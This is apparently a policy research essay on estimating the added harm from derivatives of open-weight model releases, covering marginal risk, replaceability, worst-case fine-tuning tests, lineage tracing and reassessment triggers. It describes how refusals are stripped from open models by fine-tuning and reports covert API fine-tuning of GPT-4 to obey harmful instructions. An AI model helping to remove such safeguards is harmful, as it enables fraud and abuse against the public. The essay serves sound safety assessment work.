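The second premise holds for kinds of derivatives but not for individual ones. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and someone published an uncensored version of gpt-oss within two days of the original model's release. Williams and colleagues, in their paper on downstream developers, doubt that an original developer can predict every modification. Both can be right, because the developer of a popular model can be confident that someone will remove its refusals but not know who will do it or what they will use it for.

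New skills are harder to foresee. In a study cited by Williams and colleagues, most techniques for improving a finished model raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The developer of a popular model can therefore expect somebody to improve it, but often can't tell in which field. Few models on Hugging Face have any recorded derivatives, however, and the expected harm from derivatives of an obscure model is close to zero.

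Whether the third premise holds depends on the kind of harm. Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases in early 2024. They found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images made without consent, because a fine-tuned open model lets people with no editing skills produce pictures of a specific person. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because they knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same tools. Open models have since come within months of the best closed ones on hacking tasks, so assessors need to check the second finding again, and they will need to reassess the third premise for later models too.

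### Other people's choices

A developer might object that it only published a general-purpose model, and that other people freely chose to remove the safeguards and commit fraud. François and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they compare a system designed for harm to a weapon, and a general-purpose system to a hammer, which people can misuse.

Lawyers and philosophers have long debated such intervening agents. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person normally breaks the causal link between the first person's act and the harm. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reasoned this way in *R v Kennedy* in 2007. Kennedy had handed a prepared syringe of heroin to a man who injected himself and died. The judges quashed Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter because the man had made his own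 decision.

The same court had reached the opposite result in a civil case, *Home Office v Dorset Yacht*, in 1970. Young offenders on a training exercise escaped from an island while the officers in charge were asleep, and damaged a yacht. The court ruled that the government could be liable to the yacht's owner, even though the boys had acted deliberately, because such damage was very likely if nobody watched them. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, has a similar rule. If an act is negligent precisely because somebody else is likely to exploit it, the other person's crime does not excuse the negligence.

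It is unclear which case a model developer most resembles. The officers had custody of the boys, whereas a developer has no control over the people who download its model. But the developer chooses whether to publish, and can foresee some of what will follow.

You can estimate risk without settling who is responsible. A planner who estimates how many people will die on a new road includes crashes caused by speeding, even though the drivers choose to speed and bear the blame. Leaving those crashes out would make the estimate wrong. Similarly, anyone estimating the effect of handing over a full syringe would include the likely injection, whatever a court would later decide about guilt.

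The objection is also weaker for accidents. A company that unintentionally weakens a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for customer service has not made a free and informed decision to harm anyone. François and colleagues point out that the debate over openness has focused on deliberate harm and often overlooks careless or premature use, which accounts for many of today's most pressing risks. They left questions of accountability out of their paper, so their hammer comparison should not be read as a position on what an estimate should include.

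### If makers would have used another model

Someone who wants an uncensored chatbot can usually make one from several different open models. If a developer withholds its model, the maker will probably pick another. This objection is correct as far as it goes, and the fourth step of the argument already allows for it by counting only what the release adds:

added harm = p × (h₁ − h₀)

Here p is the probability that somebody makes a certain kind of derivative from the new model, h₁ is the expected harm if they do, and h₀ is the harm that the same users would cause with the next-best model. In an invented example, a good uncensored version of the new model is 95% likely to appear and would help fraudsters reach 2,000 victims a year, compared with 1,600 using the best existing uncensored model. The release then adds 0.95 × (2,000 − 1,600) = 380 expected victims a year. Counting all the harm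 done with the new version would give 1,900, and leaving derivatives out would give zero.

A release can also add harm by making it start earlier. Suppose criminals use a fine-tune for three years and harm 50 people a month, but an equally good one would have appeared five months later. Of the 1,800 victims, the release adds only the 250 harmed in those five months. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models in hacking as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed systems before attackers have an open equivalent. A release that shortens this period adds risk even if another developer would soon have published a similar model.

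The 10a Labs census gives some evidence that makers do switch so easily. The share of new uncensored models built on Chinese bases rose from almost nothing to about half in little more than a year, and one account applied the same tool to dozens of model families. For such a maker, the choice of base model hardly matters. But the shares are totals across all makers, and they would look the same if the makers who used Llama had stopped and different people had started with Qwen. An assessor would need to follow individual accounts over time to know whether makers switched or were replaced.

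Releasing an image model can add derivatives instead of just replacing others. Uploads of adapters depicting real people jumped when Flux came out, which would not have happened if makers had merely switched from Stable Diffusion. Substitution is therefore a poor assumption for these adapters, though a reasonable one for uncensored chatbots.

Whether someone else would do the same thing matters more for estimating an action's effect than for judging whether the action is right. The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work more zealously. Taking the job might therefore slow the research, but Williams thought that George's convictions could still give him a reason to refuse. A developer might likewise decline to publish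 a model it considers dangerous even if the estimated difference is zero, but the assessment should still report that estimate.

### Closed models, papers and textbooks

If an open release is charged with what people make from it, consistency seems to require the same for closed models, scientific papers and textbooks. Some people will see this as a reason to reject the whole argument.

Closed models have derivatives too, and an assessment of a closed model should include them. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 late that year, according to Williams and colleagues. They also cite researchers who covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through its API so that it would act on harmful instructions. Other companies can distil a closed model without permission. The total risk from derivatives will often be smaller than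 for an open model, because a provider can shut down a fine-tune that runs on its own servers, although it can't shut down a student model that someone else has trained.

A paper that describes an easier way to remove refusals can matter more than a single model, because it affects every open model, including those not yet released. A chemistry textbook has probably helped a few poisoners, but withdrawing it would change almost nothing because dozens of others teach the same reactions. The principle applies to models, papers and textbooks alike, but careful study is worthwhile only where a release could make a large difference.

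The security field has already applied this reasoning to hacking tools. François and colleagues quote CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which reports a consensus that publishing such tools helps defenders more than it helps attackers, many of whom would get them anyway. CISA counts the attackers' gains even though attackers make their own decisions, and it allows for replaceability.

### Where to stop counting

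A derivative can have derivatives of its own, and nothing in the idea of descent tells an assessor where to stop.

If later generations of derivatives add less and less harm, it makes little difference which generation we stop counting at. Suppose direct derivatives add 100 victims and each later generation adds 40% as many as the one before. The total is 100 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 167, and the first three generations account for 156 of them. The 40% is invented, but a decline is likely because most derivatives are close to their base model.

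The decline doesn't always start immediately. A compressed copy of an uncensored version is in the second generation but may reach many more users than its parent, so estimates for popular models should cover at least the first two generations.

How much later harm to attribute to a release also depends on whether another model could have taken its place. The more work later makers put into a derivative, the less it usually depends on the particular model they began with. A start-up that spends millions retraining an open model could probably have reached a similar result from a different one. Later harm also stops being attributable to the release once an equally capable open model would have existed anyway. With several developers publishing strong open models each year, that point may come within months for ordinary skills, but it could take much longer for a rare and dangerous one.

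### The burden on open developers

Kapoor and colleagues warn that duties to take responsibility for downstream use are "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible" for open developers to meet, because they can hardly monitor or prevent that use. They want policymakers to show that any such burden is justified. In comments to the NTIA, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), an American civil liberties group, argues that small technology firms depend heavily on free models they can adapt, so limits on those models could hurt them more than their larger competitors. Developers who build products on closed models told CDT that frequent changes to the models and their terms made stable products harder to maintain.

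These are good arguments against making a developer prevent or pay for everything that strangers do with its model. Estimating what they will probably do is a much smaller task, and the effort can depend on the model. If a small company's model is clearly weaker than several open ones that people already use, a page of test results may be enough. For a model near the frontier, an uncensored version is the obvious one to assess first. Casper and colleagues note that an attack on a model's safeguards may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even if the model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning. As far as they knew, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

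Williams and colleagues suggest that an original developer could leave a "buffer", a safety margin for the modifications people are likely to make, which would take less work than testing many variants. If a developer considers a capability score of 50 too dangerous and expects modifications to add about 6 points, it would set a limit of 44 for the original model. The margin is only as reliable as the evidence for the 6-point estimate, but a government institute could work out typical figures once and publish them for everyone.

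Publishing an honest estimate of harm from derivatives could expose a developer to legal risk, even if the estimate is cheap to produce. In their brief on comparisons with competitors, Williams and colleagues point out that a company that recognises a risk and later weakens its protections will find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A victim's lawyer could quote a developer's published estimate to make the same case, but would have no such document to use against a competitor that estimated nothing. Any scheme that relies on candid estimates has to deal with this incentive to stay silent.

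Kapoor and colleagues disagree with the GovAI researchers here more about duties than about facts. Kapoor and colleagues accept fine-tuned image models as evidence of marginal risk, and think that cracking down on the distribution of models tailored to make intimate images is feasible and justified. They are sceptical of placing the duty on the original developer, whereas Williams and colleagues would place part of it there.

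### What useful derivatives are worth

An assessor who counts harmful derivatives has to count useful ones by the same method, and there are probably far more useful ones. Uncensored models make up roughly 2% of derivatives when the 10a Labs census is compared with Wei and colleagues' count of all derivatives, though the two counts used different methods. Most of the other 98% may be test uploads that nobody uses, so their number is weak evidence of their value.

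Some of what people make from open models is valuable. A hospital can fine-tune an open model on patient records without sending them to another company. Kapoor and colleagues consider this especially important in medicine and finance. People have adapted open models to languages that the original developers served badly, such as Thai. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which are derivatives of Meta's and Google's open models, screen requests and answers for harmful content, and François and colleagues include both in their survey of safety tools. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with enabling independent safety studies of a model close to the frontier.

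Even uncensored versions have legitimate uses. Kapoor and colleagues cite researchers who needed models without safety filters to simulate human behaviour online, including abusive posts. Developers also told CDT that a model's built-in guardrails can interfere with stress-testing their own products. The same file can therefore count as both a risk and a benefit of the release.

The value of all this in money or lives is mostly unknown. Kapoor and colleagues call the economic benefits of open models "largely undocumented" and ask competition regulators to measure them. Estimates usually rely on figures for open-source software. CDT cites a Harvard Business School analysis that found firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software didn't exist. *Beyond the Binary* cites a study that put the long-run contribution of open-source software at about 2.2% of GDP,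 and reports that GitHub had nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier. Based on these figures, the benefits could be large, but software differs from model weights, and none of the figures separates derivatives from original models.

When people could have used an existing model instead, a release adds less benefit as well as less harm. If a fine-tune of the new model saves a hospital 1,000 hours of paperwork a year and a fine-tune of an existing model would have saved 950, the release accounts for 50 of those hours. A developer can't claim the full 1,000 hours while dismissing fraud on the grounds that fraudsters would have used another model.

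Defensive uses are the most disputed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that if a system stops one attack, it can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this benefit is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The disagreement is partly about who has the staff to use a new tool. A large technology company can probably respond as quickly as an attacker, but a model that finds flaws faster than a hospital can fix them may leave the hospital worse off.

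### Why harms and benefits are hard to net

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no method for weighing benefits against risks, so it can't give a single number for the net effect of a model's derivatives. It also doesn't consider what society loses if a developer withholds a model.

Casper and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis is harder for open models because researchers can't easily track who uses them and for what. Even with better data, the analysis would be difficult because the people who gain and the people who lose are usually different. Time saved in a hospital does not help a teenager whose classmates have made sexual images of her, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

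Rare disasters also make it hard to net benefits against harms. Suppose that medical derivatives of a model would save 150 lives, and that another derivative creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is 100, so the release would save 50 lives on average. Many people would still refuse the gamble, and a small error in the probability could reverse the result, since a 2 in 10,000 chance would mean 200 expected deaths. Nobody can estimate such probabilities that precisely, so a single net figure would mostly reflect the guess about the pandemic. An assessor can avoid this by reporting the benefits and each kind of harm separately and leaving the trade-off to whoever has the authority to make it.

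### Three test cases

The easiest case is an uncensored copy that appears the day after the release. The developer could predict it, and making it required the released weights. The estimate should therefore include the copy's expected harm, minus the harm people could already do with older uncensored models. Most of the harm counts if the new model is far more capable than any other open model, and almost none counts if it is mediocre.

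This case also shows why the estimate doesn't measure blame. If the uploader had done nothing, somebody else would probably have uploaded a copy by the end of the week. Judged by the difference each made, the uploader's contribution is tiny and the developer's is large. Yet the uploader deliberately removed the safeguards, while the developer had tried to make the model refuse. Assigning responsibility requires considering intent, knowledge and control, which the estimate doesn't include.

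A fifth-generation merge is much harder to attribute. If every merge has two parents, it can have up to 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 different ancestors. If each merge is also a plain average, each round halves the change that a given fine-tune made to the weights. A fine-tune that entered at the first merge would keep only 1/32 of its change, or about 3%, after the fifth. This isn't a reliable measure of its effect on behaviour, and other merging methods keep more. But a fine-tune that contributed so little was probably dispensable, and its developer could not have foreseen this merge.

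The developer of that fine-tune can reasonably leave the merge out of its risk assessment. The developer of the base model has more reason to account for merges, because the whole family depends on that model. Neither developer can predict this merge, but the base model's developer can predict that people will merge a popular model's fine-tunes, and can include an allowance for what those merges might be able to do. An ancestor with a rare and dangerous skill deserves separate attention, because developers of later models would struggle to replace it. Few language models differ that much from their base, so an assessor loses little by not considering most of them individually.

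The last case is a release equal to a model that is already public. If that model is closed, the new release may be the first that people can modify freely, in which case most of the harm from its derivatives is new. If the existing model is open and its derivatives are as good as the new ones would be, the new ones may add almost no harm. Williams and colleagues note in their brief on competitors that biosecurity researchers sometimes reason this way. When several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, whereas work on a new pathogen adds more. However, those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike AI developers.

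Two models with equal test scores may produce quite different student models, because scores are a poor guide to how well a model works as a teacher in distillation, as the comparison of QwQ-32B with R1 showed. A famous developer's release may also attract people who had never heard of the earlier model.

A marginal risk close to zero doesn't mean the situation is safe. A comment on *marginal risk is bs*, Krueger's blog post attacking the concept, uses an example of three developers with an independent 80% chance each. If the same numbers apply to three open models, each 80% likely to lead to some dangerous derivative, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Without the third model it is 96%, so the third release adds only 3.2 percentage points, though on its own it would have added 80. Krueger replies to critics that the post targets the use of marginal risk, as an established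 concept, to justify unacceptable risks, not anyone's personal reasons for working on AI. The 3.2 points correctly measure what the third release changes, but a regulator who wants to reduce the 99.2% would have to act on all three models.

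## How could an assessment count derivatives without counting the same harm twice?

An assessor can count the same harm twice by treating an uncensored version as a new capability after a worst-case test has already measured it, or by giving each of several similar copies its own victims. A procedure with five steps avoids both errors:

1. Estimate the ceiling with worst-case tests before release.
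2. Treat any derivative below that ceiling as a change in reach only.
3. Estimate the chance that a later derivative will exceed the ceiling, and add only the excess.
4. Subtract the harm that would have happened anyway.
5. Set dates and events that trigger a new assessment.

Nobody appears to have carried out the whole procedure for a real release, but there is evidence on how well most of the steps would work.

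### Finding the ceiling

The assessor would begin by fine-tuning the model for each dangerous field, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and then merge the best fine-tune with strong related models that are already public. Merging takes so little computing power that the assessor can try many combinations. The assessor would also run two distillation experiments. The first trains the new model on answers from the strongest available teacher models, which may raise its maximum capability. The second trains an existing small model on the new model's answers to measure how much the release would improve other people's models. Finally, the assessor would quantize the best result to 4 bits to measure how much of the capability remains on cheap hardware.

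The model also needs documents and a search tool during these tests. Casper and colleagues describe a language model that had learned nothing about biological threats but could still answer questions about them when researchers supplied a textbook or scientific paper. A test without such material would underestimate what an attacker could do.

Even this test could greatly underestimate the ceiling. The result of fine-tuning depends on the learning rate, the number of steps, the training algorithm and the data, so trying every combination of five settings for each would take 625 runs. Casper and colleagues also point out that studies of tamper-resistant safeguards have focused on fine-tuning and have not yet used merging, quantization or distillation as deliberate attacks. Developers often report that their safeguards withstand thousands of training steps, but the most that outside testers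 have confirmed is several hundred. Assessors could sensibly report the ceiling as a range and have outsiders do some of the testing.

Few developers do anything like this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes malicious fine-tuning tests as uncommon and says it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, 2025) proposes changing a model's weights as a complement to ordinary tests. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, recommends evaluation methods designed for the particular risks of open models. It reviewed 37 model families released from the start of 2025 to April 2026 and found that only one met all four of its standards,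 while most met none.

### Counting people instead of models

Below the ceiling, the assessor counts each person who gains access to a capability once, however many models provide it. Suppose 200 individuals or groups could use a new model for fraud at its full capability without anyone's help (the figures here are invented). An uncensored version adds 800 who have a server but cannot remove the refusals themselves. A compressed copy of that version adds another 1,000 who don't have a server either, so reach grows from 200 to 2,000.

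A compressed copy of the model as shipped would add none of these people, and a second uncensored version would add hardly anyone.

This method works for harms that grow with the number of offenders. For adapters that generate images of real people, the assessor should count likely victims instead. For biological weapons, the number of people a model reaches matters only once the model is capable enough to help novices.

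### Forecasting improvement beyond the ceiling

The most direct forecast would come from earlier models. An assessor would take, say, ten open models whose ceilings were estimated before release, and test the best derivatives of each a year later. If three of the ten had a derivative above the estimated ceiling, the estimated chance for the next model would be about 30%. With only ten cases, though, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 65%.

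Developers have not yet published enough worst-case tests to make up even that small sample. An assessor today would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the large gains Llama and Qwen models made after training on R1's answers.

It may also be possible to predict a derivative's performance from its lineage, the models it came from. Tamura and colleagues started from a table of which models had answered which questions correctly. Their method gives each model and each question a list of numbers, and multiplies the two lists to estimate the probability of a correct answer. While fitting these numbers, it adds a penalty:

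penalty = ½ Σ A(u,v) ‖m(u) − m(v)‖²

Here m(u) is the list of numbers for model u, and A(u,v) is 1 if either model derives directly from the other and 0 otherwise. The penalty keeps the lists of parent and child models close, so the method can make a prediction for a new derivative that has few or no results of its own.

Tamura and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones. One averages the results of a model's direct relatives, and the other uses general features such as size and architecture. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores on six public benchmarks, where 1 is a perfect match.

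| Method | 18 models from the Qwen2.5-7B family | 200 models of many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage combined with patterns in past results | 0.719 | 0.579 |
| Average of direct relatives | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| General features of the model | 0.460 | 0.256 |

A correlation of 0.719 means the predictions account for about half of the variation in scores, and 0.579 means about a third. The 0.719 figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 18 models.

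In the Qwen family, the average score of a model's relatives predicted its results fairly well on hard science questions (0.433) and multi-step reasoning (0.612), but poorly on following instructions (0.175). Fine-tuning seems to change a model's behaviour more than its knowledge, which fits the evidence that removing a model's refusals leaves most of its knowledge in place.

The method is likely to underestimate a derivative that is far more dangerous than its parent, because the penalty makes each model's estimate resemble those of its relatives. For a risk assessment, this is a more serious weakness than the method's moderate accuracy, since the assessor most needs to know about such derivatives. In addition, the benchmarks measured ordinary skills, and nobody knows whether dangerous skills are equally predictable.

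*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) instead gives every model the same fine-tuning before comparing them. After this training, models that predicted text well also tended to rank high on practical tasks, which was not true across model families as released. For base models, how well they predicted text before the fine-tuning also indicated how well they performed after it. An assessor could use the same design to compare a new model's potential with its rivals'. But the results would only rank the models, and an attacker who invests more in training could make any of them more capable than it was in the test.

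### What would have happened anyway

The replaceable share is the part of the harm that would have occurred without the release, for example because people would have used another model. One way to estimate it is from the time until other open models catch up. If people use a model for T months, the harm is spread evenly over that time, and equally capable open models would have appeared after L months anyway, then

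replaceable share = 1 − L/T

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by six months to a year. An open release that matched the best closed model could therefore lead other open models by about that long. Over three years of use, its replaceable share would be 67% to 83%. With AISI's shorter lag for hacking (four to seven months), the share would be 81% to 89%. Most open releases do not match the best closed models, so their replaceable share should be higher.

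The formula assumes that competitors would catch up without help from the release. If they catch up partly by training on the new model's outputs, they would have taken longer without the release, and the true replaceable share is lower than the formula gives.

### An illustrative calculation

The four estimates combine into one formula:

added harm = N × h × (1 + p × g) × (1 − r)

N is the number of actors who can use the model's full capability once an uncensored version is circulating, and h is the harm each causes. A derivative that exceeds the ceiling appears with probability p and raises the harm per actor by a fraction g. r is the replaceable share.

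Take the 2,000 actors from the fraud example and suppose that each harms two people over three years. There is a 30% chance that a derivative above the ceiling appears early on, and it would increase the harm by half. The replaceable share is 80%, which corresponds to a lead of about seven months. The release then adds

2,000 × 2 × (1 + 0.3 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.8) = 920 victims

Of these, 80 come from the 200 actors who needed no help, 720 from the wider reach of the uncensored version and its compressed copy, and 120 from the possible improvement. An assessor who ignored derivatives would report 80, while one who counted 2,000 separate actors for each of three similar uncensored versions would report 2,760.

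The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Value used | Range tried | Added victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors before the uncensored version | 200 | 100 to 400 | 920 throughout |
| Actors after it | 2,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 460 to 1,840 |
| Chance of a derivative above the ceiling | 30% | 10% to 60% | 840 to 1,040 |
| Extra harm from that derivative | 50% | 25% to 100% | 860 to 1,040 |
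| Replaceable share | 80% | 100% to 67% | 0 to 1,533 |

The replaceable share affects the result most, and it is the only input that can reduce the result to zero within these ranges. Reach has almost as large an effect, and would have the largest if the assessor knew it only to within a factor of three. The number of actors before the uncensored version does not affect the total, because the 2,000 already include them. It only determines how much of the harm the assessor attributes to the derivatives.

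The chance of improvement has little effect on the total here because the formula applies the same replaceable share to the extra harm as to the rest. For the extra harm, that share should be zero if the better derivative can do something that no other open model could have done in those three years. The extra harm then rises from 120 victims to 600 and the total to 1,400, and varying the chance of improvement between 10% and 60% moves the total from 1,000 to 2,000. An assessor of a model with a rare and dangerous skill therefore needs a much better forecast of later improvements than an assessor of an ordinary chatbot.

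When another developer assesses a new release a year later, it should include the uncensored version in its baseline, and the better derivative too if that has appeared. The first developer counted only a 30% chance of the better derivative, so the two assessments won't add up exactly. Over many releases these errors would roughly cancel out, provided the forecasts are right on average.

### Tracing a derivative to its parent

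To check the forecast after release, an assessor has to know which models were derived from the released one. Uploaders name a parent for fewer than a third of the models on Hugging Face, so the assessor has to get the rest of the evidence from the weights.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for telling which of two related models is the parent, which requires a third model from the same family. Training usually moves two fine-tunes of one parent in unrelated directions, so the paths from the parent to each fine-tune are almost at right angles. But the paths from one fine-tune to the parent and to the other fine-tune point in fairly similar directions.

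If the models had only two parameters, the parent might be at (0, 0) and the fine-tunes at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosine of the angle between the paths to the other two models is 0 from the parent and 0.71 from either fine-tune. In real language models, it averaged 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from a fine-tune.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 language models from 16 families. It identified the parent in 95.3% of cases with one additional relative for comparison, and in 99.4% with all available relatives. A variant found the original base model in all 16 families. The method also worked on three families whose models had all been quantized to 8 bits, where it identified all 37 parent–child pairs correctly using all the relatives. The researchers did not test the 4-bit copies that many people run at home.

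Li and colleagues treated uploaders' statements about which model came from which as the correct answers, so their results depend on those statements being accurate. The method also assumes that the models are already sorted into families, and it has not been tested on models whose origin was deliberately disguised.

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, tested whether a suspect model descends from a particular parent. They build a third model from the difference between the suspect's and the parent's weights, then give all three models the same questions. If the suspect is a descendant, its answers combined with the third model's should match the parent's. The test correctly identified 97% of true descendants in a Llama family and 99% in a Qwen family, and wrongly flagged 2% and 1% of unrelated models,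 respectively.

Those false-alarm rates are low for a legal dispute over one model but high for a search of a whole hub. Among the roughly 440,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, they would produce between 4,400 and 8,800 false matches for a single parent. An older test that Li and colleagues used to sort models into families would produce about 180, since it wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. It found 146 of 160 true descendants.

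### Why merges and distillation remain hard

Li and colleagues' method usually detects that a merge of two fine-tunes descends from their common base model, with 96 to 97% accuracy when it uses one other relative. It does not identify which fine-tunes were merged, and Li and colleagues make no claim about merges across model families. The base model's developer could therefore count a suspicious merge among its derivatives, but the developer of one of the fine-tunes would often not know that its model was involved.

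Distilled models are harder still to trace because the student has none of the teacher's weights. Shang and colleagues simulated a thief who fine-tunes a stolen image classifier and then distils the result into a much smaller network. To test the student, they distilled it back into a network with the original's structure and compared that network with the original. They detected 76% of the best students, which classified 65% of images correctly, while the original classified 90% correctly. When the students' accuracy was only 49%, they detected 36%.

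Better students were easier to detect, which is reassuring because they are likely to matter more. But Shang and colleagues tested the method only on image classifiers. A language model trained on R1's answers usually starts from another developer's weights and may learn from several teachers, so there is no reason to expect a similar detection rate.

For distillation, an experiment before release may be more useful than tracing distilled models afterwards. The assessor can train two copies of the same small model, one on answers from the new model and the other on answers from the best existing open teacher. If the first copy scores 60 on a test of dangerous capability and the second scores 57, the release adds 3 points, no matter who later distills the new model. Each training run would cost less than $10,000, based on the estimate for DeepSeek's largest distilled model.

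### Watching derivatives after release

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that no mechanism exists to evaluate derivatives before people use them. The number of models is a large part of the problem. Tamura and colleagues' benchmarks contain about 21,000 questions, and putting all of them to the 653,000 derivatives with a known parent would take nearly 14 billion answers. They report that ten questions per model, combined with lineage, gave almost as good a prediction as a full evaluation, which would reduce the total to 6.5 million answers.

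A hub or government institute could use such a quick test to choose models for closer study, but ten general questions won't reveal a specialist skill, so it would also need other signals, such as download counts and descriptions that mention hacking or biology. 10a Labs found that a few model families dominate among uncensored models, so testers could start with those. Casper and colleagues list evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved problem. Testing how each derivative responds to further tampering would be especially expensive.

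*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* proposes a checklist on which uploaders would state whether they had tested safety after distillation or other training, and how the result compares with the base model. This would help with careless modifications, but someone who deliberately publishes an uncensored version has no reason to run a safety test. Any method that relies on public files would also miss derivatives that people keep private.

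Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signals for these private derivatives, such as patterns of abuse on comparable closed models, which the provider can observe. If criminals start using a closed model for a new type of fraud, others are probably trying it with open models too. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that such signals do not make private use visible and that monitoring methods for open models are still underdeveloped.

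### When to reassess

The NTIA advised the US government in 2024 to compare its evidence on open models with thresholds of concern before deciding whether to act. A developer could do the same for a single release, and should write down the thresholds beforehand so that it isn't tempted to move them later. Several events could change the inputs to the calculation:

| Event | Input to update |
|---|---|
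| A public derivative scores above the ceiling | The ceiling, and the chance of further improvement |
| A much stronger open teacher or a better training method appears | The chance of improvement |
| A compact uncensored copy appears, or hardware prices fall | Reach |
| A rival publishes an equally capable open model | The replaceable share |
| Police or closed providers report a new kind of misuse | Harm per actor |

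A threshold for test scores has to allow for chance. Suppose the ceiling is 60% on a test with 200 questions, and the developer plans to reassess if any derivative scores 65% or higher. If 1,000 derivatives each had a true accuracy of exactly 60%, about 84 would reach 65% by luck. Giving those 84 a second test with new questions would reduce the false alarms to about seven.

The review dates should depend on how long the model will stay ahead of other open models. If others will catch up within seven months, an annual review would come too late to affect any of the added harm. A first review after one month, then one every two months, would suit such a release better.

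### What a developer can still do

After publication, a developer can warn users, offer a repaired version, ask hubs to delete dangerous derivatives and tell defenders what to prepare for. It can also hold back larger versions of the model or its successor.

The fraud example shows roughly how much less these measures achieve than a decision before release. If the better derivative appears early, the release adds 1,200 victims, nearly all of them in the seven months before other open models catch up. Withholding the model would have prevented all of this added harm. If a review after one month led to warnings and deletions that prevented a tenth of the remaining harm, it would spare about 100 people. After six months, the same measures would spare about 20.

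A forecast is therefore most useful before release, when evidence about derivatives is scarcest. A developer can gather some of that evidence by first letting outsiders fine-tune the model through an API. Casper and colleagues suggest placing few restrictions on the training data at this stage, so that the developer can observe realistic misuse. The developer can test the resulting fine-tunes and, unlike after an open release, shut down any that prove dangerous. Some malicious users would probably wait for the weights, so the developer would still need its own worst-case tests.
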